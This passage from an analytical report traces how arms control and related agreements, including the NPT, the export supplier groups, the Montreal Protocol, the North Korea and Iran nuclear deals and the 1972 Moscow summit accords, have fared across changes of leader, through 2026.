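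Michael Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, describes the argument in Washington over the Multilateral Force, a jointly run nuclear force that the United States had offered its NATO allies. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without a bomb of its own, and Moscow strongly opposed it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Kennedy had set up in 1961, saw the plan as a barrier to a treaty and thought it could be dropped. Many of the State Department's Europe specialists wanted to keep it to hold on to West German loyalty and encourage European integration.

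After China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, President Johnson took the question of nuclear proliferation away from the agencies and gave it to ten senior outsiders under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary. In January 1965 they told him unanimously that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was an overriding American interest and that he should compromise on the Multilateral Force. Johnson did not act on their advice for more than a year. He was preoccupied with Vietnam, and West Germany had an election in September 1965.

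Historians cannot say exactly when Johnson gave up the force. George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel and one of the main American negotiators, thought the turning point came in the summer of 1966, after the Senate passed Senator John Pastore's resolution urging a treaty. The earliest sign Bunn found in the records was a warm letter of congratulation that Johnson sent Pastore on 13 June.

After that the officials made quick progress. ACDA's director, William Foster, and the Soviet diplomat Alexei Roshchin had key roles, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1954-1968*. The two governments had submitted rival drafts in 1965, but in August 1967 they submitted identical ones, with the article on inspections left blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Moscow accepted American weapons on the territory of some NATO countries, under full American control,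 because the treaty would keep West Germany non-nuclear (Foreign Service Journal, 2020). Governments began signing on 1 July 1968.

Johnson's backing mattered most on the Multilateral Force, because ACDA could draft a treaty but could not cancel a NATO project that the State Department wanted. It is harder to show that the treaty would have failed without him. The project might well have died under another president, since Britain privately opposed it, NATO had no consensus on it, and the congressional committee on atomic energy opposed transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. If Johnson's decision was indispensable, the NPT counts as a mixed agreement, and the agency-built group loses its most famous success. I would keep it in that group because officials proposed the treaty and wrote its terms, but it is a close call.

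The Soviet Union changed leaders before serious drafting began. Khrushchev fell two days before the Chinese test. By early December Andrei Gromyko, who stayed on as foreign minister, had told his American counterpart that the new government attached great importance to the question.

The American handover was riskier because it fell between signing and ratification. After Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the Senate put off its vote, a delay favoured by Richard Nixon, then the Republican candidate. Once in office he asked the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did by 83 to 15 in March 1969, but he privately told his officials not to press other countries, West Germany in particular, to join. Nixon put little effort into the treaty, but it didn't need much from him and took effect on 5 March 1970. One would expect an agency-built agreement to fare this way under a lukewarm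 successor.

Ten new American presidents have kept the NPT since then, and so have five new leaders in Moscow, counting Putin as leader throughout Medvedev's presidency. The treaty also outlasted ACDA, which the Clinton administration merged into the State Department in 1999. By then the IAEA had been running the inspections for decades. Italy, at West Germany's urging, had secured a clause limiting the treaty to 25 years unless its members decided otherwise, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

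The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) now has 191 parties. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a closing document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The treaty's five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals.

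The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the legal obligations remain, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Both could be right, since the failures have not released anyone from the treaty but do weaken the review process. Non-nuclear states use the review meetings to press the nuclear powers to keep their side of the bargain, and the next one is not until 2031.

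### The supplier groups

Countries that sell sensitive technology also coordinate, without a treaty, on what they will refuse to sell. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers reactors, nuclear material and the equipment for making it. The Australia Group covers ingredients and tools for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones.

Officials started each of these agreements after an alarming event or in fear of one. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, so seven supplier countries began meeting quietly in London and published their guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. After Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, some of them made with Western ingredients, Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985 to coordinate their licensing rules. The missile regime began with a study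 that Reagan ordered in 1982. Officials from the seven big industrial democracies then negotiated for several years and announced the regime in 1987.

All three are political commitments, but members write the agreed lists into their own export laws, which are binding at home. This is the main reason they have survived. A licensing officer in Washington or Berlin checks each application against the list, whoever is head of government. If one country refuses a sale, it tells the others, and members of the nuclear and Australia groups are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. Exporters complain about the rules, but they would object more if only their own government had them. The work stays with specialists whom few politicians notice, as with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

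The whole arrangement therefore stays in place if a leader does nothing. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an extreme example. It held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991, yet members went on applying its guidelines. After the Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, the group started meeting again and added a second list for equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses. The 1978 guidelines have lasted through eight changes of American president, and the other two groups have lasted through seven. Trump's January 2026 order to leave dozens of international bodies did not include any of the three groups.

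Leaders can still secure exceptions to rules built by agencies. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has barred reactor sales to countries, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that do not accept inspections at all their nuclear sites. In 2005 George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed on civilian nuclear trade, which that rule forbade. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted an exemption for India, but the group granted it in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

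Every decision in these groups needs the consent of every member. This made joining safe, because nobody could impose a new restriction on a government that objected, but it now slows the groups down. China has blocked India's application to the nuclear group since 2016, largely on the ground that India has not joined the NPT. Russia belongs to both the nuclear and the missile groups, so since 2022 members that are sanctioning it have still needed its consent to update the lists.

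The damage is clearest in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a related group that covers conventional arms and electronics, where Russian objections have held up many updates. In 2024 the United States and several allies began adopting matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking tools outside the arrangement. This gets around Russia's objections, but other governments are free to ignore the new controls.

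In the missile regime, the United States got around a blocked decision differently, by reinterpreting a rule on its own. The regime's strictest category covers anything that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, including large drones, which were hardly exported when the regime began in 1987. The United States failed to persuade the other members to relax this rule, so in July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as belonging to the less restricted category. The Biden administration kept this interpretation.

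The Australia Group has had an easier time updating its lists because it never admitted Russia or China. In 2020 it added ingredients for the Novichok nerve agents, the type used in the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England. But it leaves out China, one of the world's largest chemical exporters. A group that includes rivals covers more of the trade but may end up with outdated lists, and I doubt there is a general answer to this trade-off.

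### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Although it is not an arms control agreement, its members also had to give up a profitable technology and trust others to do the same.

The UN Environment Programme, led by the Egyptian scientist Mostafa Tolba, organised the talks from the early 1980s. Environment ministries and diplomats negotiated, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a State Department team under Richard Benedick working together for the United States. The talks first produced the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed members to little beyond research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. In September 1987, governments agreed that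 industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

Reagan had to step in once, in 1987, when some of his officials, including the interior secretary, wanted a much weaker position. He sided with the EPA and the State Department. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0. DuPont, the largest producer, had already dropped its opposition to international limits and expected to sell the substitutes.

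The treaty's most unusual feature is the way officials can tighten it. Panels of scientists, engineers and economists report to the members at least every four years. The members can then *adjust* the schedule for any chemical the protocol already covers. If they try for consensus and fail, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries. An adjustment binds every member without fresh ratification, so a president does not have to go back to the Senate for a new treaty. In 1990 the members turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

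The members have always reached consensus on adjustments. But a member that holds out knows the others could outvote it, so its position is weaker than Russia's in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Adding a new family of chemicals is harder, because it takes an amendment that each country must ratify. The 2016 Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. Trump did not send it to the Senate in his first term, but in December 2020 he signed a spending law that included a phase-down of HFCs. American manufacturers of HFC substitutes had lobbied for the phase-down. The Senate approved the amendment under Biden by 69 votes to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour.

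The Montreal Protocol has lasted through seven changes of American president, and all 198 of its parties are still in it. In January 2026 Trump ordered US withdrawal from the UN climate convention but not from the protocol, although it now limits HFCs, a major group of greenhouse gases. His administration has been less supportive of the work behind the protocol. The EPA proposed in 2025 to relax several deadlines for equipment that uses HFCs, and the White House proposed closing the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency.

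That office matters for compliance. In 2018 NOAA scientists found that global emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, Beijing cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions dropped again. A government could make cheating much easier by closing a few laboratories, even while staying in the Montreal Protocol.

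### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In spring 1994 North Korea was removing enough fuel from its Yongbyon reactor to yield plutonium for several bombs. The Clinton administration was preparing sanctions and reviewing plans for a strike. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, with Clinton's reluctant consent, and Kim Il Sung told him that North Korea would freeze its nuclear programme if talks resumed. Carter announced this on CNN before the White House had decided how to respond.

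Kim died three weeks later, so the agreement went through its first change of leader before it had a text. His son Kim Jong Il kept the offer open. Robert Gallucci, an American assistant secretary of state, and the North Korean diplomat Kang Sok Ju then negotiated the details in Geneva and signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October. By this report's definitions, the agreement had a mixed opening and a bureaucratic text.

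North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States would organise the supply of two modern reactors, with a target date of 2003, and provide 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first one was running. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, was to build the reactors. North Korea would dismantle the frozen facilities only when the new reactors were complete.

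The text was a political commitment. Clinton added a letter to Kim Jong Il promising to use the full powers of his office to get the reactors built, but those powers expired with his term. Republicans won both houses of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them called the deal a reward for blackmail. Congress had to fund the oil every year, so they could hurt the deal without repealing anything. Oil deliveries often ran late, and workers did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002.

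George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with critics of the deal in senior posts. In October 2002 his envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials with intelligence that their country was buying equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The freeze named only the plutonium plants, and the deal covered enrichment only through a clause committing North Korea to an earlier declaration between the two Koreas. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

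It is therefore disputed who ended the agreement. North Korea had been cheating since the Clinton years, when the leaders who approved the deal were still in office on both sides, so turnover did not cause the breach. But a breach can lead to renegotiation instead of collapse, and a president whose supporters despised the agreement had little reason to renegotiate. The freeze on plutonium had held for eight years. After the agreement collapsed, North Korea extracted the plutonium from the fuel that inspectors had been guarding.

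### The Iran nuclear deal

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, is the best example of careful staff work in this group. Obama had authorised a secret channel through Oman, where officials established that Iran would negotiate limits on enrichment. Foreign ministries then spent almost two years on the text. Ernest Moniz, the American energy secretary, and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, settled many of the technical terms. Both had trained as nuclear scientists, and specialists from the US weapons laboratories checked the calculations.

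The agreement ran to about 160 pages. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. IAEA inspectors would monitor the programme from the uranium mines onward. The Carnegie Endowment's *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (2025) quotes the arms control scholar Steven Miller as saying that no state had ever willingly accepted so many constraints or so much transparency.

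Obama could not have got the 67 Senate votes needed to make the 2015 Iran nuclear deal a treaty. The administration told Congress that the deal was a set of political commitments and that nobody had signed it. Congress gave itself a chance to reject the deal, and no Republican in either chamber supported it. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving it. In the Senate, 58 members voted to proceed to a vote of disapproval, but 60 were required, so the minority was able to block it and the deal went ahead.

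The UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal did have legal force, but it did not oblige the United States to stay. Trump, a new president from the other party who had campaigned against the agreement, withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. This case therefore lacks the doubt about cheating that surrounds the North Korean one.

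Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them, reaching 60 percent enrichment in 2021. Biden tried to restore the deal, but the US withdrawal had made that harder. One obstacle was Iran's demand for a guarantee that the next president would not also withdraw, which Biden had no power to give.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran stopped IAEA access to them. Britain, France and Germany then cited Iran's violations and used a clause of the UN resolution to bring back the old sanctions, which took effect on 28 September (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). On 18 October, when the resolution was due to lapse anyway, Iran declared that it was no longer bound by any of the limits (Oelofse, 2025, *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*).

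On paper, the deal fell three weeks short of its planned ten years. The United States was outside it for most of that time, and Iran exceeded the deal's limits for about six years.

Leaders' envoys negotiated its replacement. Trump's negotiators and Iran exchanged proposals early in 2026 but did not discuss monitoring in detail, according to an anonymous official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and a memorandum ended the war in June. Under the draft that American officials read to reporters, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

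Follow-up talks stalled within months. On 13 November the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan where it believes Iran keeps its most enriched uranium, and asked for access to count the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). By then Trump had told his vice-president, JD Vance, to drop the negotiations and concentrate on domestic matters. On 1 December he said that the United States was no longer looking for an agreement "in any way, shape, or form", according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026). The 2026 memorandum did no better than the detailed agreement, and ran into trouble under the president who made it.

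### Staff work and votes

| Agreement | Approval in the United States | New US presidents | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Senate, 83–15 | 10 | In force; three failed reviews in a row |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | No vote; written into export rules | 8 | Operating; consensus slows changes |
| Australia Group | No vote; written into export rules | 7 | Operating |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No vote; written into export rules | 7 | Operating; US rereads the drone rule |
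| Montreal Protocol | Senate, 83–0 | 7 | In force |
| Agreed Framework | No vote; hostile Congress from 1995 | 1 | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
| Iran nuclear deal | House against; Senate minority blocked disapproval | 1 | US left in 2018; over in 2025 |

The third column counts presidents from the year an agreement took effect or its members published their guidelines. In total, new presidents arrived 41 times and two agreements ended. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the same few presidents recur in every row, and Trump and the younger Bush account for both endings. The table also leaves out negotiations that agencies never finished, such as the long, fruitless talks on troop cuts in central Europe.

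I think an agreement's legal form is mostly a sign of how much political opposition it faces. Both of the nuclear deals that failed were political commitments, and Nyarko found that Senate treaties outlast executive agreements. But the supplier groups are no more binding than the Iran deal was, and they have lasted since the 1970s and 1980s. Nor did Senate approval keep the United States in the INF Treaty. The agreements with lopsided Senate votes had the other party's support from the start, and the supplier groups never attracted organised opposition, while the two nuclear deals had opponents who were waiting to take power. With only two cases, we cannot separate the effect of a missing Senate vote from the effect of the hostility that made the vote unwinnable.

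Whether anyone at home would lose from an exit also mattered. American chemical companies had invested in replacements for CFCs and HFCs, and they lobbied Republicans to stay with the Montreal system. Nobody in the United States made money from the fuel oil sent to North Korea, and most American companies could not trade with Iran even under the 2015 deal because older US sanctions remained. Boeing was an exception. It had a large order from Iran's national airline, but it did little to resist losing the order in 2018.

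The staff work gave the IAEA good evidence that Iran was complying, and it kept North Korea's plutonium under seal for eight years. But the officials who wrote those texts had no way to win the opposing party's support. That was up to the president and congressional leaders, who would have had to give sceptics a say in the terms, as Kennedy did with the test ban. Republicans were almost certainly unwilling to support the Iran deal, so Obama concentrated on keeping enough Democrats to stop Congress from rejecting it. This allowed the deal to take effect but gave the next president no reason to keep it.

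## Agreements signed at one summit but made by different routes

It is hard to tell how much the route mattered by comparing Kennedy's test ban, which passed to his own vice-president, with Clinton's deal with North Korea, which passed to a president whose supporters despised it. The agreements from the Moscow summit of May 1972 avoid several of these differences, because the governments of Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed all eight main documents in one week. The two navies wrote one, civilian agencies wrote four, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, worked out another in secret with the Soviet leaders. The other two, which limited nuclear weapons, came from two sets of talks that ran at the same time.

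Nixon chose this division of labour. According to the Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 March 1972 that Kissinger was in complete charge of the summit and would assign lesser subjects to the bureaucracy. State Department historians wrote this once-secret study without access to White House records, and they worked for the department that Nixon had shut out, so its account of the back channel needs checking against Nixon's tapes and Kissinger's telephone transcripts, which mostly support it.

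### Two negotiations about the same missiles

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began as an idea of President Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who wanted to avoid a costly race to build anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. The formal talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, the director of ACDA, the US arms control agency, led the American delegation, and Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one. At their first meeting they agreed to keep the talks secret and hold no press briefings (Tal, *SALT Begins*).

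By the end of 1970 the talks had stalled over what to limit first. Moscow proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, leaving offensive missiles for later. Some American officials liked this, because a country facing weak defences has less reason to build more missiles. Nixon and Kissinger refused because the Soviet Union was adding missiles quickly while the United States was not, and the planned ABM system was the main American bargaining chip.

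Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, reconstruct what happened next from Nixon's secret recordings. On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and offered Dobrynin a trade. The United States would accept an ABM agreement if the Soviets started no new land-based missiles while the two sides negotiated a lasting limit. The leaders would exchange letters recording the bargain, and the delegations would fill in the details. Secretary of State William Rogers, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Smith knew nothing about the offer.

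Nixon and Kissinger distrusted these officials and blamed them for leaks. Nixon also wanted the credit, and he often mentioned how much Kennedy had gained politically from the test ban. After four months of private exchanges, the two governments announced on 20 May 1971 that they would conclude an ABM agreement together with "certain measures" on offensive weapons.

### What each channel settled

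The agencies and delegations settled most of the ABM Treaty. Its central provision, a low limit on defended sites, came out of an argument inside the US government that *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces. Laird's department wanted a twelve-site system called Safeguard. In August 1969 the first phase of Safeguard survived in the Senate only because the vice-president broke a 50–50 tie. Laird's officials concluded that Congress would not pay for more than two sites, and then wanted to limit the Soviets to two as well. The State Department and ACDA wanted few sites or none, because they thought missile defences made war more likely.

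In April 1970 the United States therefore proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviets accepted the idea in principle. The Defense Department soon regretted the offer and pressed for four American sites and one Soviet site. After a year of argument the delegations were back near the starting point. The treaty allowed two sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one.

The delegations also wrote the definitions that would let each side recognise cheating, such as how powerful a search radar could be and how a country could test its air-defence missiles. They agreed that a country's two ABM sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that it could not join them into a defence of one large region. As the summit began, Smith sent Kissinger a list of open points in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. They included what counted as a submarine launcher "under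 construction" and the procedures for dismantling old launchers, which a joint Standing Consultative Commission would draw up.

The back channel settled the main terms of the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The United States wanted a five-year freeze, but the Soviets first offered 18 months. By late March 1972 Kissinger had got Dobrynin up to three years, and Brezhnev accepted five when Kissinger visited Moscow secretly in April. On the same visit Brezhnev proposed a ceiling of 62 Soviet missile submarines with 950 launchers. The American figures would be 41 submarines and 656 launchers.

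Kissinger himself had suggested unequal numbers in March, and Dobrynin was baffled. "There must be some angle. What is it?" he asked. Kissinger argued that the United States had no plans to deploy more submarines in those five years, while the Soviets might otherwise build about 80. Later analysts have often thought 80 too high. Rogers and Smith worried more about how the inequality would look at home than about its military effect.

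### The drafting problems

Because two channels were open on the same subject, neither American team could be sure what the Soviets had been offered. Early in May 1971, over dinner and then for five hours on a boat trip, Semenov described to Smith a package very close to Kissinger's secret offer. Smith took it for a new Soviet proposal and wanted to answer it. On 11 May Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin to complain, and Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything. The State Department has published the conversation. Kissinger could not correct Smith without revealing the secret channel, so the United States was close to replying formally to an offer that had come from its own White House.

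Kissinger also had trouble over individual words. He wanted the Soviet letter to say that the two sides would conclude the ABM and offensive agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin said the letter already implied this, and that going back to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, would take another two weeks. Kissinger settled for recording the American understanding in his own memorandum. Within days Semenov's delegation was saying that talks on a freeze would start only after the ABM text was complete. The Russian version of the public announcement had "treaty" where the English had "agreement", and Dobrynin had to issue a press release confirming the English text.

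Smith learned about the channel over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the announcement. In his record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he called the drafting loose and refused responsibility for it, though he thought the bargain was good. Kissinger told him that only a highly secretive process could have produced the bargain.

Kissinger himself left the most damaging gap in early 1971, when he did not press Dobrynin on whether the freeze would cover missiles on submarines. He had to reopen the question a year later, with a summit date already fixed.

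During the summit Nixon kept Smith's delegation in Helsinki, partly so that Smith would not share the credit. Brezhnev accepted an American proposal to keep the ABM sites 1,500 kilometres apart, unaware that the delegations had already compromised on 1,300, which remained the agreed figure.

The talks on missile size went worse. Nixon and Kissinger proposed that no missile could grow by more than 15 percent. In Helsinki, Smith's military adviser saw that the limit would halt Minuteman III, the new American missile with several warheads, and Smith cabled a correction. Then Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, withdrew Brezhnev's concession on missiles and offered only a promise not to enlarge silos "substantially". Kissinger protested that Brezhnev himself had called the similar word "significantly" meaningless and wanted a limit of 10 to 15 percent, according to the State Department's *Memorandum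 of Conversations*.

They agreed to limit increases in silo dimensions to 15 percent. Kissinger did not realise that making a silo 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent at the same depth (1.15 × 1.15 = 1.32). The Soviets were already developing a much larger missile, the SS-19, that would fit in a silo enlarged within this limit.

On 26 May the Soviets accepted the last American terms and insisted on signing that evening. The delegations finished the text on their way to Moscow, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed copies that contained errors. They signed corrected copies privately the next day.

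### Did the back channel help?

Kissinger was proud of the speed of SALT, which took two and a half years, compared with four for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he also credits the channel with the agreement on access to Berlin and with the summit itself. Raymond Garthoff, who served on Smith's delegation, accepts that the channel found a new basis for agreement, but says in an interview published by the National Security Archive that the delegations could have reached a similar result if Nixon had let them explore the same ideas.

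Semenov's boat trip partly supports Garthoff, because it shows that the Soviets could discuss the bargain through official talks. But Semenov may have been echoing what Kissinger had already offered. The agencies in Washington were also split between those who wanted an ABM agreement first and those who wanted more ABM sites. Someone had to overrule one group, and only the president could, but he could have done so by sending Smith new instructions instead of using a secret channel.

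The State Department historians concluded that the confusion in Moscow did not fundamentally change the agreements. The political damage was larger. Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control* recounts how officials Kissinger had kept uninformed or outmanoeuvred, among them Paul Nitze of Smith's delegation, became leading critics of his next agreement. Senator Henry Jackson, with 42 co-sponsors, attached a resolution to the Interim Agreement asking for equal numbers in any later treaty. Ford took that demand to Vladivostok.

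### The Soviet General Staff and ministries

The back channel bypassed the American agencies but not the Soviet ones. While negotiating the May 1971 announcement, Dobrynin told Kissinger that for the first time in his nine years as ambassador, the whole Soviet government was working on each sentence.

CNA (2024), an American research organisation, describes a "Big Five" of senior decision-makers and a "Little Five" that coordinated their staffs. The Big Five represented the defence and foreign ministries, the KGB, the Party's central apparatus and the managers of the arms industry. The General Staff's Main Operational Directorate, which plans the use of nuclear weapons, supplied most of the expertise.

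The officers guarded that knowledge even from their own diplomats. At one SALT session Semenov was confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile, and General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior officer on his delegation, corrected him. Ogarkov then asked an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because it "need not concern our civilian colleagues", according to The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*.

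In Moscow in 1972 the same system limited what Brezhnev could promise. After he talked with Nixon, the Politburo met, and Gromyko then brought the delegation's old position to his night session with Kissinger. Smirnov, who ran the arms industry, negotiated technical points for the Soviet side. Kissinger had only a few aides, and at some meetings he had no American interpreter.

The Interim Agreement was therefore leader-driven in the United States but much less so in the Soviet Union. The Soviet bureaucracy supported its main terms from the first day, while the American bureaucracy did so only after the signing. This difference matters if officials keep agreements going. CNA sees no comparable process for arms control in Russia today, and expects the military offices that carried out past agreements to lose skills and institutional memory while none is in force.

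### The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement

The ABM Treaty passed the Senate easily. It had no end date, and the Standing Consultative Commission met regularly to deal with complaints. The five presidents after Nixon kept it, though some were unenthusiastic. In the 1980s Reagan's officials argued for a looser reading that would allow tests of space-based defences. Meanwhile, the Soviets built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. They admitted the violation in 1989 and later tore the radar down.

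George W. Bush, the sixth president after Nixon, wanted a national missile defence that the treaty forbade. The National Security Archive noted in autumn 2001 that, after the September attacks, his administration was determined to remove the treaty's strict limits. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. None of the five leaders who had succeeded Brezhnev by then had withdrawn from it.

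Bush withdrew from the treaty under a clause that let either side leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith, the Americans who agreed with him, and the Soviet delegation had thought the clause unnecessary, but Defense Department officials and Kissinger's staff insisted on it. Laird's officials regarded the treaty as a pause during which the United States could improve its technology and wait for a more willing Congress. So officials designed the treaty to last but also included a way to leave it.

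The Interim Agreement had a much shorter life. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, it froze the number of missile launchers at 1972 levels but let each side modernise them and replace old ones with new submarine launchers. It expired in October 1977, when the United States had its second new president since the signing and Brezhnev was still in power. The successor treaty was not ready, so both governments said they would keep to the old limits, and they broadly did until 1986.

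The Interim Agreement was meant to last five years, so its expiry is little evidence of whether leaders' promises are weak. But it was short because it was the part on which the two sides agreed least. Garthoff judges that it put off most of the difficult questions about offensive weapons, including limits on missiles with several warheads.

### How the navies' yearly review works

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. After several collisions the Johnson administration proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviets accepted in 1970. The naval staffs met for nine days in Moscow in October 1971 and for nine more in Washington in May 1972. William Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed of the negotiations to practical talks between officers who avoided political attention.

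In the main dispute, Soviet officers wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the question, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Russian officials were still raising it forty-five years later.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which US Navy secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed on 25 May 1972, forbids simulated attacks and shining searchlights at the bridges of the other side's ships, and sets standard signals. The Federation of American Scientists lists three procedures that keep it working. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. Complaints go through the naval attachés at each embassy rather than through ambassadors. The two navies also meet every year to review incidents.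 The first such meeting produced a 1973 protocol extending the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

The yearly meeting changes behaviour because both navies want something from it. John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when one kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American pilots approached Soviet bombers.

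Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how the Americans nearly postponed the 1980 IncSea review. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and in April the US Navy counted several violations around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship watching exercises in the Barents Sea. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, considered a delay. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The delegation went to Moscow on schedule but turned down the banquets outside the capital. Soviet officers kept reminding their guests that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

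### Have the reviews continued since 2022?

The U.S. and Russian navies have probably not continued their annual INCSEA reviews in the usual form since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. There had been earlier gaps of several years, but the navies met in Moscow in June 2016 and in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017, according to U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*. They met again in 2018 and 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, and resumed in Moscow on 25 May 2021. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) is the latest public notice of a review. The two navies used to announce these meetings, so their silence since the invasion suggests that none has taken place, though they may have met quietly.

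Neither government has ended the agreement itself. According to CBS News, the United States and Russia agreed in February 2026 to restore the high-level military contacts they had suspended in autumn 2021. The restored contacts make a review easier to arrange, but they are a separate channel.

Russia still values such agreements. *Дания отказалась от предложения РФ по предотвращению инцидентов на море* (Kartashov, 2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes Russia's embassy in Copenhagen as saying that they have long been in force with many NATO countries. Denmark has none and in October refused to discuss one. A month earlier, a Russian corvette had fired two red flares towards a Danish military helicopter in the Baltic.

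### Space, environment, science and the Basic Principles

The relevant American agencies negotiated the four cooperation agreements, with the State Department taking part. The space agreement led to the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975, and the others set up joint committees on science and technology, the environment and medicine. The agreements looked similar but had different later histories.

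When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan punished Moscow by letting the space and science agreements lapse in 1982. Both ran for five-year terms and could be extended only if the two governments agreed. The environmental and medical agreements renewed automatically unless one side gave notice, as the navies' agreement still does, and all three continued. A new space agreement followed in 1987, and the United States and Russia replaced the environmental agreement in 1994.

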